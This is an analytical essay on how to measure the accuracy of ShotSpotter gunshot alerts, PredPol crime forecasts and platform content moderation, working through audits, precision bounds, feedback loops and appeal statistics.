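ShotSpotter has long claimed 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false-positive rate across all its customers, and says it derived these figures from police departments. It paid a consulting firm to check them. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) confirmed the claims for 2019 to 2021, and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) extended the check by a year. City auditors who used police records got very different numbers. The New York auditors counted the alerts that police had confirmed as shootings, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counted those that led to a report of a gun-related crime.

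| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Economics | 97.63% "accuracy" | alerts, less errors of any kind that police reported | 270,367 alerts in 2022, all customers |
| Edgeworth Economics | 0.36% "false positives" | false alerts that police reported | the same alerts |
| NYC Comptroller | 8% to 20% | alerts confirmed as shootings | alerts in each of eight months, July 2022 to June 2023 |
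| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 9.1% | alerts that led to a gun-crime report | 50,176 police responses, January 2020 to May 2021 |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 10.9% | the same 4,556 alerts | the 41,830 responses with a recorded outcome |

The company calculates its "false positive rate" as a share of alerts, so the rate is one minus precision and implies a precision above 99%. Its accuracy figure also counts shots that the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place, which made up roughly 5,400 of the 6,400 errors reported in 2022.

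Chicago's two percentages are easy to mix up, and even the inspector general's summary pairs the 9.1% with the smaller total. Neither percentage accurately measures gunfire. The list of gun crimes includes illegal possession, so an alert counted if officers found a gun on someone nearby, whether or not anyone had fired it. The most common outcome code, "Other Police Service," covered 29,480 alerts and gives no information about the noise.

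### Errors that only customers report

The 0.36% depends on a chain of events. An officer has to realise that an alert was false, the department has to tell the company, and the company has to investigate and agree. An alert that nobody complains about counts as correct. If P is precision and v is the share of false alerts that get through this chain,

reported false alerts as a share of all alerts = (1 − P) × v.

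If police report every false alert, 0.36% means a precision of 99.6%. If they report one in 100, precision is 64%, and if they report one in 200, it is 28%.

Chicago's police seem to have reported very few false alerts. Max writes that the company, in answer to a subpoena, listed 27 notices from 2020 in which the city asked it to reclassify an incident. Even if all 27 concerned false alerts, they would account for only 0.08% of that year's 34,167 alerts, a total I added up from the inspector general's monthly counts. Fewer than one alert in ten that year led to a gun-crime report.

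Edgeworth tested whether it mattered that some customers report far fewer errors than others. It removed the 10% of customers that reported least, then instead raised their reporting to the level of the customer at the 10th percentile. Measured accuracy fell by less than 1% in both cases. But this test compares customers only with one another, so it would miss underreporting common to all of them. Suppose half of all alerts were false everywhere, and the most diligent police force reported one in 50 of its false alerts while the least diligent reported none. Every customer's alerts would then look at least 99% correct, and removing the least diligent would change almost nothing. To detect this, Edgeworth would have needed an outside check on a sample of alerts that drew no complaint.

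For at least one month, New York's records contradict the company's figure of 0.5%. In June 2023, officers recorded 47 of 940 alerts (5%) as unfounded, meaning that they attributed the noise to something else, such as firecrackers. The company's rate could hold for New York only if about nine in ten of those 47 were gunfire.

### What New York's records allow

Of the 940 alerts that month, police confirmed 122 and could not settle 771. Let N be the number of alerts, C the confirmed ones, U the unfounded ones and M the unsettled ones. If q is the share of unsettled alerts that were really gunfire, then

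precision = (C + q × M) / N.

The police don't know q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Precision is therefore at least C/N and at most (C + M)/N, which equals 1 − U/N. For June 2023 the limits are 122/940 and 893/940, or 13% and 95%. These are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the records when we assume nothing about the missing labels. The gap between them is M/N, here 82 percentage points, and more alerts of the same kind would not narrow it.

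The bounds rely on officers being right about the alerts they settled. The police count an alert as confirmed if they find casings, guns, video, victims or eyewitnesses, or if someone calls 911 to report a shooting. People called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed alerts, and callers can mistake fireworks for gunfire just as reviewers can. If all 89 callers had been wrong, the lower limit would be 33/940, or 3.5%. That is very unlikely, but the audit doesn't show how many of the 89 were confirmed by a call alone.

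### Why officers may find nothing

SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* argues that an unconfirmed alert may still have been a gunshot, because gunmen leave, often after picking up their casings. This is a good objection to reading 13% as the precision, but it doesn't support a figure of 97%, because a backfiring truck leaves nothing behind either.

The police department added that its tracking report records only what officers conclude at the scene, so the true number of confirmed shootings may be higher. The auditors replied that the department doesn't track later confirmations, and that this is no reason to avoid measuring. Both points are fair. Later evidence of gunfire would raise the lower limit without changing the upper one, so tracking it could only help the company's case.

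Brad Lander, the Comptroller at the time, described the results less carefully than his auditors did. He told CBS News that the system "got it wrong 87 percent of the time", and NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) quotes him describing the 87% as car backfires and other loud noises. His auditors' records support that description for 5% of alerts. Max, a harsher critic of the technology, warns that the 89% of Chicago responses that found no evidence is not a false-positive rate.

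The company also argues that the police wouldn't waste money on a system that gave mostly false alarms. But the department had never calculated what share of alerts it confirmed, so its continued use of the system is weak evidence of precision. A stronger argument is that precision is the wrong thing to measure if fast responses save lives. Officers reached alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than outdoor shots reported by 911, and the gap would be larger if it included the time people take to call. A city could reasonably accept many false alarms for that, as Chicago might accept many wrong names on a list of people to help. It would still want to know how many, because alerts take up officers' time and can lead to police stops. New York's officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they didn't confirm, counting one officer per alert. In Chicago, police stopped at least 1,740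 people in connection with specific alerts over 17 months.

### Assumptions that would narrow the range

The company's objection amounts to a claim about a quantity that nobody has measured. Let s be the chance that officers confirm an alert when it really was gunfire. If the confirmed alerts are all genuine, C/N = P × s, so

P = (C/N) / s.

The same equation applies to tax audits when examiners miss some of the cheating. If officers confirm every real shooting, precision is 13%. If they confirm half, it is 26%, and if a quarter, 52%. Precision reaches 95% only if they confirm about one real shooting in seven. Officers could miss that many because they often search in the dark, and an alert may be 25 metres off and still meet the contract's standard for location. One in seven may still seem low for incidents that officers reach within five minutes, and Max notes that the three gun models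 most common in Chicago crimes are all semi-automatic pistols, which throw out a casing with every shot.

Supporters of the technology often cite a 2016 Brookings Institution study, which found that residents of Washington, DC called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents. If people report so little gunfire, the lack of a call is weak evidence that an alert was false. But the study used ShotSpotter data to count the incidents, so a firework that triggered an alert would count as an unreported shooting. The 12.4% figure therefore can't show that the alerts are accurate, because it was calculated by treating them as accurate. The same method applied to New York's 940 alerts, 89 of which had a matching call, would give a reporting rate of 9.5%, however many of the alerts were false.

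Other assumptions use New York's own records.

| Added assumption | Precision in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| None | 13% to 95% |
| Police can prove real gunfire at least as often as they can prove a false alarm | 13% to 72% |
| Police confirmed real gunfire as often as in July 2022 | 13% to 65% |
| Unsettled alerts resemble settled ones | 72% |

The last row is what an analyst gets by dropping the unsettled alerts and dividing 122 by 169. This would be right if officers could settle real and false alerts equally often, and there is no reason to expect that. Gunfire can leave casings, holes, wounded people and frightened callers, while a slammed dumpster lid leaves nothing. If t is the chance that officers can show a false alert to be false, then U/N = (1 − P) × t, and dividing one equation by the other gives

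P / (1 − P) = (C / U) × (t / s).

P is 72% when t equals s, and lower when false alarms are harder to prove, because t is then smaller than s. The assumption in the second row therefore cuts the upper limit to 72%. That assumption seems fairly believable, though fireworks still going off when officers arrive would be easy to identify.

The assumption about July 2022 works like the comparison of tax examiners. Police confirmed 20% of alerts that month. Since precision can't exceed 100%, they must have confirmed at least 20% of the alerts that were real shootings. If they were equally good at confirming shootings in June 2023, when they confirmed 13% of alerts, precision was at most 65%. In the worst month of 2023, when they confirmed 8%, it was at most 40% under the same assumption. The comparison is reasonable for June and July, which have similar weather and daylight, but weaker for a winter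 month, when fewer people are outside to see or hear anything. It would fail if the department had changed how officers record their findings.

The only assumption in the table that raises the lower limit on precision is that unsettled alerts resemble settled ones, and it is the least plausible. Showing that precision is above 13% requires evidence about the unsettled alerts.

### A score that false alarms cannot lower

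New York's contract sets a target of 90% for detecting outdoor gunfire. The city and the company calculate the score as

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + misclassified shootings).

A missed shooting is one that police confirmed and the system didn't detect. A misclassified shooting is one that the system picked up but the software or a reviewer dismissed. The formula looks like recall, except that the numerator counts every alert instead of only the correct ones. Each false alarm therefore adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises the fraction unless it is already 100%. Three invented systems, each with 100 real shootings to detect, show the effect.

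| Shootings detected | False alerts | Shootings missed | Contract score | True recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 80 | 120 | 20 | 91% | 80% | 40% |
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The system in the top row is the best of the three and the only one that fails the target.

In Manhattan in February 2022, the system published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and misclassified 5, for a score of 78%. With the same 30 failures, it would have met the target if it had published 270 alerts, whatever noises had set off the extra 165.

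The formula also counts every alert as a success without requiring evidence, but counts a missed shooting only if police confirm it. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or misclassified shootings, which gives a score of 88%. If police confirmed a fifth of those alerts, the highest monthly share the auditors found citywide, the system caught about 304 of 517 confirmed shootings, or 59%.

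In the first half of 2023, the score rose above 90% in all five boroughs. The confirmed share of alerts fell to between 8% and 13%, from 20% and 17% in the two months of 2022 that the auditors checked. Reviewers publishing more doubtful noises could explain both changes, but the figures don't prove that this happened. The company says that it moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, which would raise the score by improving detection. The season may also have affected the confirmed share, since four of the six months in 2023 fell in winter or early spring.

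If SoundThinking misses the target in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, and the city has collected such credits. Lander's office said in 2025 that the contract has no penalties for false alerts, and SoundThinking answered that its contracts do contain performance standards with financial penalties. Both statements are true, because the penalties are for missed shootings. Lander told Smart Cities Dive that he wanted a clause reducing the fee when there are too many false alerts. That clause would need a workable definition of a false alert. If every unconfirmed alert counted, the company would be penalized for real shootings in which the gunman picked up the casings. If only unfounded alerts counted, the penalty would shrink when officers searched less thoroughly.

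### What would settle it

In a live-fire test, testers fire guns at known places and times and count how many shots the system reports. The company has done this, but Max objects that it tested in parking lots and playing fields on a quiet autumn night, with an unusually dense set of microphones, and didn't measure false alerts. A trial of a rival system, SECURES, in two Virginia cities was better because independent agencies ran it and set off fireworks as well as firing guns. Max concludes that only such controlled tests can give error rates, since nobody knows the truth about alerts in the field.

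A controlled test can't give precision by itself, because precision depends on how much of the noise in a city is gunfire. The test results have to be combined with data from deployment. In Chicago, reviewers passed 43,060 of the 691,392 sounds that the software marked as gunfire, or 6.2%. If a test showed that reviewers pass 95% of real gunshots, the precision of the alerts would depend on how often reviewers wrongly pass other noises.

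| Other noises that reviewers wrongly pass | Real gunshots among the 691,392 sounds | Precision of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 38,500 | 85% |
| 2% | about 31,400 | 69% |
| 5% | about 9,400 | 21% |

The middle column is calculated from the number of gunshots that would lead reviewers to pass 43,060 sounds in total. A small difference in the reviewers' error rate changes the answer greatly because they hear so many noises. The company could measure that rate by recording fireworks and backfires of known origin on its own sensors and adding them to the reviewers' normal queue without telling them. The measured rate would apply only if the test noises were as hard to judge as the ones the software usually sends.

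New York's police can already play each alert's audio on their phones, so the city could send a random sample to outside experts. But the experts would hear the same clip as the original reviewer and might make the same mistake. Better evidence would come from another source, such as street cameras, neighbours' doorbells, or a second search in daylight. The police couldn't do this for all 771 unconfirmed alerts in a month, but they could do it for a random 100 of them. Suppose they found that 30 were gunfire and 50 were not, and couldn't settle the other 20. The range for precision would narrow from 13–95% to 38–54%, or about 31–62% after allowing for sampling error. At four hours each, the investigations would take about as much time as officers spent that June on alerts they didn't confirm.

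*Matching with emergency calls.* A 911 call and a casing are separate signs of the same shooting, so their overlap can be used to estimate how many shootings leave neither. In June 2023, 89 confirmed alerts had a call and 33 had other evidence only. If officers had also found physical evidence at 45 of the 89, they would be finding it at about half of real shootings. The 33 would then be about half of the shootings without a call, which makes about 65 of those and 154 shootings in total, a precision of 16%. If officers had found physical evidence at only 5 of the 89, the total would be about 676 and the precision 72%. The police could count the overlap from their own files.

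The method assumes that an unreported shooting is as likely to leave evidence as a reported one. That is doubtful, since ten shots on a busy corner probably produce both more casings and more calls than one shot in an alley. If so, the true total would be higher than the estimate. The calls also depend partly on the system. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a 2020 study of St. Louis in which 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed ShotSpotter. People may stop calling once they know that the system alerts the police.

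San Jose, California, began testing a gunshot detector from Flock Safety in February 2023 and published the results. The detector sent 123 alerts in its first four months, and the city confirmed 50% of them as gunfire, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024). That is about four times New York's share for June 2023. It gives a much higher lower bound on the precision of Flock's alerts, but it doesn't show that Flock's system is more accurate, because San Jose may have been better at finding evidence. A fair comparison would run both systems over the same streets and have the same officers answer all the alerts without knowing which system sent each one.

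### Contracts in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Lander declined to register New York's contract renewal with SoundThinking because it included an extra one-year extension that the city's purchasing rules don't allow. His office said the audit had played no part. The company replied that the police had asked for the extension and that the problem was easy to fix.

Other cities have continued to buy the service without settling how accurate it is. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, 2026, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the system was still running in August after its contract had expired, and the city was in new talks with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*). In October, Springfield,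 Illinois, was considering a three-year renewal for $1.1 million (Gardner Lara, 2026, *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal*).

Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024 and has since moved back towards the technology. Mayor Brandon Johnson announced a test of a new system in six police districts, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). In a November referendum, voters overwhelmingly supported bringing gunshot detection back, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Two weeks later, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). CBS News reports that the city has also been changing its plan for the test. Chicago's police answered about 3,000 ShotSpotter alerts a month in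 2020 and early 2021. Even if the six test districts produce only a third as many, the city could thoroughly investigate a random 100 a month and have a usable estimate of precision within a few months, provided it sets aside the officers before the test begins.

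## Crime forecasting: checking predictions against police reports

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that forecast where crime would happen. The company was closing down, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, and SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, took over its engineers and customers in 2023. The software divided a city into squares about 500 feet on a side. For each police shift, it listed the riskiest squares and the type of crime to expect in them, and the company wanted officers to pass through those squares between calls.

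Each forecast is a flagged case, and it is correct if a crime of the predicted type happens in the square during the shift. Nobody sees every crime, so anyone checking the forecasts has to use a proxy label, usually a police report.

The forecasts also come entirely from police records. George Mohler, a mathematician who co-founded PredPol, adapted a model that seismologists use for the aftershocks of earthquakes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the risk in a square as

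risk = long-run rate + sum over past crimes of θ × ω × e^(−ω × time since the crime).

The long-run rate reflects the crimes of the past year. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, so at θ = 0.2, five burglaries lead to one more. ω sets how quickly that extra risk fades.

### What a patrol does to the evidence

Officers who act on a forecast can change whether a crime report appears. A burglar who sees a police car may go home, which makes a correct forecast look wrong. Officers may also come across an offence that nobody would have reported, which makes a forecast look right when it would otherwise have looked wrong.

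Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured both effects in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police there added home and shop burglaries to the crimes the software used, which changed the list of squares officers received. The software kept producing the old list in the background, so Jabri could compare squares officers were told about with squares of similar risk that they weren't told about.

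Sending the list of squares to the police cut serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares, against an average of 9.3. Someone checking the predictions against police reports would therefore have found between a quarter and a third fewer hits. Calls about shots fired roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, and recorded traffic incidents may have risen too. Jabri had no record of where officers went, so these are the effects of sending the list, whether or not officers followed it.

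### The Plainfield check

One way around the problem is to check only the forecasts that the police ignored. The Markup, an American news outlet that investigates technology, found several years of forecasts on an unsecured server. It asked 38 police departments when their officers had visited the squares named in the forecasts. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough data to use. Officials there said they never used the software to direct patrols.

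According to The Markup's account of its method, the software made 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018, or 80 a day. The reporters left out 129 forecasts because officers had been in the square at the forecast time. They compared the other 23,631 with the city's crime reports, 336 of which concerned the types of crime being forecast. They counted a forecast as correct if a report of the same type fell inside the square during the shift, which lasted just over 11 hours. They enlarged the squares to 600 feet because some addresses were imprecise and Geolitica's own squares varied in size.

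Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a report, so precision was below 0.5%. For robberies and aggravated assaults, 32 of 5,722 forecasts matched (0.6%), and for burglaries about one in 1,000 did. Geolitica didn't respond to the findings. Its website had quoted a Plainfield sergeant who praised a forecast that came within ten feet of a restaurant robbery. By The Markup's count, a robbery or assault forecast matched a report about once every nine days, so a match like the sergeant's could occur even with a precision of 0.6%.

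### What leaving out patrolled squares does not fix

Excluding the patrolled squares ensures that no known police visit deterred a crime or produced a report in the squares that were counted. In Plainfield, the exclusion removed only 0.5% of the forecasts and barely changed the results. None of the 81 patrolled squares in the two main categories had a matching report, but only about 0.3 would be expected to have one at the rates above.

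The method worked because Plainfield's police ignored the software. In a city that followed it, the unpatrolled squares would be the ones officers chose to skip, perhaps because they thought them safe, and precision there could be lower than precision overall. Even in Plainfield, "unpatrolled" means only that no visit was logged. The department logged 212 visits in nearly ten months, and its officers must have driven through the squares far more often than that.

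Unreported crime is a larger problem. The Markup cites a 2019 government report that found only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. If that rate held in Plainfield, and unreported crimes were as likely as reported ones to fall inside the squares, the precision of robbery and assault forecasts would be about 1.4% instead of 0.6%.

The matching rule matters even more. When the reporters accepted any kind of crime report as a match, 18% of forecasts were correct. That figure includes matches to offences the software wasn't trying to forecast, such as fraud and drinking in public, and to ShotSpotter alerts, which Plainfield filed among its crime reports and which police elsewhere usually can't confirm. The stricter rule may be too strict for burglary. Jabri found long gaps between when burglaries and car thefts began and when they were reported, so a forecast for the right shift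 can be counted as wrong if the file contains only the report time.

Plainfield is also one small city. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that Geolitica had warned her department that the software might not work well where there is little crime. Plainfield received 80 forecasts a day, but people never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in a single day. If each of the 336 relevant reports had matched exactly one forecast, precision would have been only 1.4%. One crime can match several overlapping forecasts, so the true maximum was somewhat higher, but no forecaster could have achieved high precision with so many forecasts.

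### How a low hit rate can beat chance

Popular Science's *The Santa Cruz Experiment* (2011) describes a ride with police in Santa Cruz, California, during the software's first live test. The map for Linden Street showed a 2.06% chance of a crime there that day. The company's founders never promised that most squares would see a crime. Mohler compared the forecasts to weather forecasts and said they were meant to make patrols more efficient.

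If a forecast gives each of 100 squares a 2% chance of crime, it predicts no crime in about 98 of them. Such forecasts should be tested for calibration, as predictions of a patient's risk are. The Markup instead treated each forecast as a yes/no prediction, which is how an officer with a list of squares has to treat it.

Plainfield's figures can at least be compared with random guessing. The city covers about six square miles, or about 465 squares that are 600 feet on a side. The table's estimates for random squares are rough because they assume that crime is equally likely everywhere and at every hour.

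| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with a matching report | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Same, for random squares | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Reports that fell inside a forecast | 20 of 139 (14%) | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| Same, for random squares | 2% | 3% |

The Markup concluded that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That is fair for burglary, but for robbery and assault the software was about 12 times as precise as choosing squares at random. Random choice is easy to beat, though, because crime is concentrated in a few places. The Markup mentions a study of Seattle in which 4.5% of the city's blocks had half of all reported crime over 14 years. A list of those blocks, made with hindsight, would have contained 11 times as much crime as the same number of random blocks. Plainfield's officers presumably knew their own trouble spots, so the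 useful comparison is with the squares that they or a police analyst would have picked.

### A trial against police analysts

Mohler and colleagues compared an analyst's predictions with the software's in the Southwest Division of Los Angeles. For every 12-hour shift, each chose 20 squares on the map. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random each day, and didn't know that there were two kinds. To keep patrols from affecting the results, the researchers scored each method on the days when officers didn't receive its map. They also made the comparison in two districts of Kent, England, where officers received neither map. Five of the seven authors held PredPol stock.

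| Share of reported crimes inside the squares | Los Angeles Southwest | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4.7% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Analyst | 2.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Map of the past week's crimes | 2.9% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Random squares | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The software beat the analysts everywhere, and it also beat a simple map of recent crimes. The table shows recall, though, and precision also depends on how many squares were chosen. In Los Angeles the software chose about 4,680 squares over 117 days, and 46 reported crimes fell in them, a precision of about 1%, against roughly 0.4% for the analyst. In Maidstone the software's precision was about 2.6%. The founders' own evidence therefore implies that about 99 of every 100 squares the software chose in Los Angeles had no reported crime, which is close to what The Markup found in Plainfield.

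When patrols in Southwest received the software's map, the share of crimes it predicted fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. Mohler and colleagues expected a fall because patrols should prevent some of the crimes. The change could also be chance, since there were only 46 hits in one period and 38 in the other.

The researchers then estimated the effect of patrols on crime, using data from 510 days across three Los Angeles divisions. On days with the software's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4%. The researchers calculated the 7.4% relative to having no patrols in the squares, although CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of crime programmes, describes it as a gain over the analysts' maps.

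The analysts' maps were associated with about half a crime fewer per 1,000 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects, 0.51 crimes with a standard error of about 0.67, wasn't significant either. Only the choice of map was random, and officers decided how long to spend in the squares. They have less spare time on busy days, so part of the link between more patrol and less crime may exist because crime reduces patrol time.

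A trial can show that a forecasting system is useful without establishing whether any one forecast was right. It compares average crime under two policies, so researchers don't need to know what would have happened in a patrolled square without the patrol. For the same reason, a trial can't measure precision, the share of forecasts that are right. Patrols could prevent many crimes when only 1% of forecasts are right, or none when half are.

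Trials of this kind also need a lot of data. *Was the pope to blame?* discusses an experiment in which crime fell visibly but the result wasn't statistically significant, because serious property crimes are rare in tiny areas over a few hours. If a crime occurs in 1% of squares, a trial needs about 40,000 squares in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth.

### Forecasts that feed on their own results

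Crime reports can become less accurate labels the longer a city follows the forecasts. Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this in *To predict and serve?* (2016) with drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

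They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent officers to the areas that already had the most arrests, and black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents. In a second simulation, police recorded 20% more crimes wherever the software sent them, and those crimes went into the next day's data. The software's forecasts for the targeted squares rose further and further above its forecasts for other squares.

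No police force had acted on these forecasts. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company didn't forecast drug crimes, precisely because police enforce drug laws selectively. That is a good defense of forecasting car theft, which owners usually report themselves. But *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* shows that victims' reports can mislead too. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 40 in the other. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to reports will send 60% of patrols to the first area, and its forecasts there will also seem more accurate.

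Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour stands for the area where the crime happened. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that colour, put the ball back and add a new one for each crime they find. In the Oakland data, one area starts with 609 balls and another with 379. An officer would find an average of 3.69 drug crimes a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second. The first area has 56.7% of the crime, so Ensign and colleagues want it to get 56.7% of the patrols.

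The table starts with 61.6% because 609 is 61.6% of the balls. It shows what happens if new records completely replace the old ones in each round, as they would about every 180 days in software that looks back 180 days.

| Round | Patrols in first area | New records per day, first area | New records per day, second area | Next round's patrols in first area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 2.27 | 1.08 | 67.8% |
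| 2 | 67.8% | 2.50 | 0.91 | 73.3% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 2.71 | 0.75 | 78.3% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 2.89 | 0.61 | 82.5% |

The split of patrols already reflects the real difference in crime, and each round multiplies it by that difference again. After ten rounds the first area gets 96% of the patrols, and in the long run it gets all of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that one area also ends up with all the patrols if officers find crime on 11% of visits there and 10% of visits to the other area. Their result describes only the long run. Starting from an even split, the area with the 11% rate would take 23 rounds, or about 11 years, to get 90% of the patrols.

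If residents' reports get half the weight, the feedback loop is much weaker. The paper's formula then gives the first area about 60% of patrols in the long run, three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area.

The loop also makes police records useless for checking the forecasts. If the records contain only crimes that officers found on forecast patrols, every recorded crime is in a forecast area, so measured recall is 100% however bad the forecasts are. Payment fraud models have the opposite problem, because the frauds that the old model blocked are missing from the data.

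Jabri's results suggest that the direction of the feedback loop depends on the type of crime. Patrols reduce burglaries and robberies, so the software will underrate the risk in the squares where it sends officers. Patrols may add traffic offences to police records, so software that used those offences would overrate the risk in those squares.

### Discounting what the police found because they were there

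Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the records. If the software sends police to an area 90% of the time, it should ignore 90% of the crimes they find there. Suppose two areas have equal crime, and officers find one crime a day wherever they go. Over 100 days they record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. Discarding 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves 9 records for each area, which reflects their equal crime rates.

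This method also works for unequal areas. In round 1 of the Oakland example, the software keeps 38.4% of the 2.27 records from the first area and 61.6% of the 1.08 from the second. That leaves 0.87 and 0.67 records, so the first area's share is 56.7%, the correct value. The software would handle resident-reported crimes differently, since those reports don't depend on where the police went.

Ensign and colleagues note that this is a version of inverse-probability weighting, the method Stripe used for released payments. Weighting the records instead of discarding any would turn 90 and 10 into 100 and 100. When the researchers applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm in simulation, its forecasts settled around the true proportions, though they remained noisy.

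Like Stripe's method, the correction requires a known, nonzero chance of selection, which here means each area's chance of being patrolled. In the urn model, police choose where to patrol at random each day. In practice, the software lists only the 20 or so riskiest squares per shift, so most squares have no chance of a forecast patrol. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if, for example, officers search people more readily in one area than in another.

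A police force could measure precision with a let-through sample by leaving a random tenth of the forecast squares off the officers' maps. Los Angeles received about 1,000 forecasts a day, so withholding a tenth would give 10,000 unpatrolled forecasts in 100 days. If 100 of them had a matching report, precision would be between 0.8% and 1.2%, not counting crimes that nobody reported. Residents of those squares would lose only an occasional extra patrol. Plainfield, at 80 forecasts a day, would need more than three years to collect as many.

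### Bans and successors

SoundThinking moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-planning product, ResourceRouter, and said it hadn't bought the code that made the forecasts. It had bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018. Santa Cruz, where Mohler's software had its first live test, banned predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but this ban doesn't cover forecasts about places.

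## Content moderation: when the true label is a judgement

When Facebook or YouTube removes a post, the company can keep a copy and review it later, so a removal is easier to check than a crime forecast. But the reference label is somebody's interpretation of the platform's rules on what users may post.

The rule can also change. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced rule changes to allow more speech. A reviewer who applied the new rules to posts from the month before might count some removals as mistakes even though they were correct at the time. To measure a classifier's precision, reviewers need to apply the rule in force when the classifier acted.

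Platforms get evidence about their errors from user appeals, which are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret. Reviewers also re-read a random sample of removed posts to estimate precision, and check a sample of everything people view to estimate how much the system misses.

### What appeals can show

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 20,000 of those posts. It could report an error rate of 2% (20,000 of all removals) or 40% (20,000 of the appeals). Neither figure gives the share of removals that were wrong, because nobody has reviewed the other 950,000 again.

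The table shows three situations that would all produce these appeal figures, assuming that the platform decides every appeal correctly.

| Wrong removals | Wrong removals that users appeal | Correct removals that users appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (2.5%) | 80% | 3.1% |
| 170,000 (17%) | 12% | 3.6% |
| 400,000 (40%) | 5% | 5% |

The 40% figure is right only if people appeal wrongful and correct removals equally often. As in Michigan's benefit cases, people with a good case have more reason to appeal, so the true error rate is between 2% and 40%. Where it falls in that range depends on the share of wrongful removals that are appealed, which the platform's records don't contain.

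The range also depends on the platform deciding appeals correctly. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. A week later it rejected their appeal and told them they could not ask for another review (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). This would count as a correct ban in appeal statistics. Meta said the same month that it would let AI decide more of these appeals. If the AI makes the same mistakes as the system that issued the bans, it will reject valid appeals, and both the 2% and the 40% figure will fall.

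Outside bodies avoid that problem, since they don't work for the platform. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to an independent body, and eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. But those are only the cases that users cared enough to pursue. They may also include decisions to leave a post up, since Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, lists complaints about such decisions among the disputes it accepts (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The 52% therefore can't be applied to the millions of removals that nobody disputed.

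### Re-reading a random sample of removals

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a better method, in which people label samples of the posts Meta has acted on as violating or not violating. The share they label as violating is the estimate of precision, which Meta publishes as a 95% confidence interval. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

Meta says the measurement covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions. The uncovered actions matter, as do the payments that Adyen excludes from its random sample. If the measurement covered 80% of removals and found 91% precision, overall precision could be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

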